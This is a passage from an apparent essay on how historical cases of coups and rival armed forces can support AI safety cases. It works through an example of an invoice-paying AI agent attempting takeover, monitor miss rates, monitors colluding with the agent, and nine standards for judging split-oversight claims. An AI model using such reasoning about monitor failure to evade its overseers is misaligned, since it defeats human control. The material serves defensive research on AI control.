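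The two worries are easier to reconcile if the evidence required depends on the precaution's cost. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would help prevent a $1 billion loss. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a fairly weak historical argument might support an effect that small. If the precaution is also easy to undo, there is little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

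However, this arithmetic can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough loss. It also ignores other uses of the same resources. If the same unit spent on improving one monitor would lower the risk by 0.3 points, adding a second monitor that lowers it by 0.2 points is the wrong choice, even though its benefit would exceed its cost.

### What a safety case has to show

A developer makes this kind of choice formally in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer bears the burden of proof. Hatz describes a similar principle in nuclear regulation called affirmative safety, under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

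Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. The main claim of its safety case might be that the agent has no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the payment system in a year. The company breaks this into two smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The agent has at most a 2% chance of attempting a takeover in that year, and the monitors would miss at most 5% of attempts:

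0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

The argument covers only this use. If the company later lets the agent sign contracts, it needs a new one.

History can contribute to this safety case in a few ways. It can add to the list of dangers, since the Mamluks are a reason to ask what happens if a monitor sides with the agent. It can suggest a test, such as replacing the first monitor with one that approves everything. It can also help explain why a second monitor might be useful.

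Historical data on coups can't supply the 5% figure. In De Bruin's data, 28% of coup attempts succeeded against rulers with many counterweights. Using that figure in the calculation gives 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056, more than five times the limit. So even if we assume that monitors work exactly like palace guards, the system is not safe enough.

Tests can supply evidence of how often a company's monitors fail. If the monitors stop all of 59 independent attempts, the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of attempts of that kind. De Bruin found only 29 coup attempts against such rulers in half a century, and a company could run twice as many tests in a day. It would still have to show that the tests resembled real attempts.

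A quick way to find out how much a historical premise matters in a safety case is to delete it. If the main claim is still as well supported, the premise was harmless background. Otherwise, the argument depends on the premise, which needs the same scrutiny as any other evidence.

### Nine standards

The standards below apply to historical premises that an argument depends on, not to illustrations or claims that something is merely possible. History that fails a standard still has some value, but the advocate then has to claim less.

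1. Declare how you found the cases. Otherwise readers can't correct for a bias towards dramatic ones. The argument passes if a second person could follow its written search rule and end up with nearly the same list.

2. Include the survivors. Collapses alone can't show whether a feature made collapse more likely. A reader should be able to find four numbers, namely how many regimes fell and how many survived, both with the feature and without it. The argument fails if any of them is missing, or if the survivors never faced a comparable threat. Milford Haven looked safe partly because so little had happened there yet.

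3. State the rival explanations. Rulers with two armies may have survived because they were rich. To pass, an advocate has to name the most plausible rival and give at least one piece of evidence that would be less likely if the rival were true.

4. Give the scope conditions. Without them, an advocate can explain away every failure after the event. The test is whether somebody who doesn't know how a case ended could tell if it meets the conditions.

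5. Name the mechanism and the mapping. An advocate should write down each step by which the cause worked and put its counterpart in the AI system beside it, including who takes the ruler's place. If the conclusion relies on a step with nothing beside it, the argument fails.

6. Check each difference against the mechanism. Long lists of differences prove little, as Bundy's memorandum showed. An argument passes if its advocate has evidence of a repair for every step of the mechanism that a known difference breaks. Where a difference favours the argument, the advocate also has to say how long it is likely to last.

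7. Look for counter-cases. People tend to stop searching once they find a case they like. A pass requires the advocate to report the strongest case on the other side, ideally one that an opponent chose. The advocate must then either accept the damage or exclude the case by a condition fixed beforehand.

8. Test the claim on AI systems. In Chen's institutional red-teaming, the best rule for one model was the worst for another, so even a result from AI may not carry over. The claim passes if tests on the models in question support it and the testers decided in advance what would count as failure. An untested claim can pass only as a hypothesis, and only if it names the result that would refute it.

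9. Match the claim's strength to the evidence. The possible strengths run from illustration through possibility, hypothesis and estimate to the justification of a design. An argument fails if its wording belongs to a higher level than its evidence has reached. Feeling sure is no substitute. INFORMS reports that experts' high-confidence forecasts of conflicts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. With 68 forecasts in one group and 35 in the other, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that confidence helped.

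Published guidance already covers much of this. Geddes, and Collier and Mahoney, wrote about choosing cases and including different outcomes, and process-tracing handbooks tell researchers to test rival explanations. Walker and Cohen asked for stated scope conditions. Bartha's account of analogy supports writing out the mechanism and checking differences against it, which sharpens Neustadt and May's two lists. Green and Armstrong's procedure makes people search beyond their first analogy, though not specifically for counter-cases. Törnberg proposed testing institutional principles on AI agents, and Vermeer warned against overstating what history shows. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) offers a model of the steps policymakers should take before inferring that an intervention that worked once will work again.

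The rest is synthesis. No published source discussed so far lists these nine standards together for AI safety arguments. The pass-or-fail tests, the requirement to say who takes the ruler's place, and the use of five strengths are new. Nobody has checked whether arguments that pass do better than arguments that fail. Green and Armstrong's method is the only part of this guidance with measured forecasting results, and those came from eight human conflicts.

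An advocate could also go through the list in bad faith, as an official can with Neustadt and May's routine, so the grader should be someone who doesn't benefit if the argument succeeds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same for companies' safety claims, under the motto "trust but verify".

### Grading the claim about split oversight

The running example is the claim that AI oversight should be split among several monitors that check one another, because rulers who kept rival armed forces were harder to overthrow. Stated this way, the claim fails every standard. It includes no rule for finding cases, no examples of rulers who stayed in power, no mechanism, and nothing else the standards require. It is fairer to grade the claim using the best evidence available.

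| Standard | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How the cases were found | Pass | De Bruin's data cover security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 |
| Survivors | Pass | The data include coups that failed, with many counterweights and with few |
| Rival explanations | Pass, narrowly | Soldiers resisted in coups that De Bruin traced, which a ruler's wealth alone would not predict; rulers still chose whether to counterbalance |
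| Scope conditions | Pass | Military coups, weak norms against them, and a separate force near the seat of power |
| Mechanism and mapping | Fail | Guards resisted because they stood to lose; monitors have no known counterpart to this |
| Differences | Fail | Choosing dissimilar models may reduce shared errors, but nothing known replaces the guards' stake |
| Counter-cases | Pass | De Bruin reports coups that succeeded and the added risk of civil war |
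| Tests on AI systems | Fail | Nobody has compared a pair of monitors with one monitor on the same budget |
| Strength | Fail | "Should be split" justifies a design, but the evidence supports only a hypothesis |

The failures all come from the inference from historical regimes to AI. More research on coups would do little to fix them. Under the earlier illustrative figures, even proving the finding about regimes would raise confidence in the claim about AI by only 5 percentage points. Training monitors to report takeovers regardless of their own interests wouldn't change the grade for mechanism either, because palace guards resisted for other reasons.

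To pass all nine standards, the claim has to stop asserting that split oversight works. The strongest version that passes is probably this:

Between 1960 and 2010, military coup attempts in states with weak norms against coups were probably less likely to succeed if the ruler had a second armed force under separate command near the seat of power. The second force seems to have resisted mainly when its members expected to be worse off under new rulers, and in the Dominican Republic in 1965 some members joined the rebels. AI monitors may have no such stake in stopping a takeover, so developers who are considering a second monitor should test whether it still stops takeovers after the first has failed. The second monitor should be able to stop the agent without the first's agreement, and the two should make few of the same errors. If the pair doesn't prevent at least 5 more takeovers per 100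 attempts than one monitor with the same total budget, the case for splitting oversight of the tested models fails.

This version of the argument meets the standards for mechanism and differences because it leaves the missing stake as an open question. It meets the standard for testing because it specifies a result that would refute it. However, the threshold of 5 is a judgement about how much a second monitor must add, and a developer guarding something more dangerous might accept less. The recommendation to developers has changed from splitting oversight to testing a particular kind of split.
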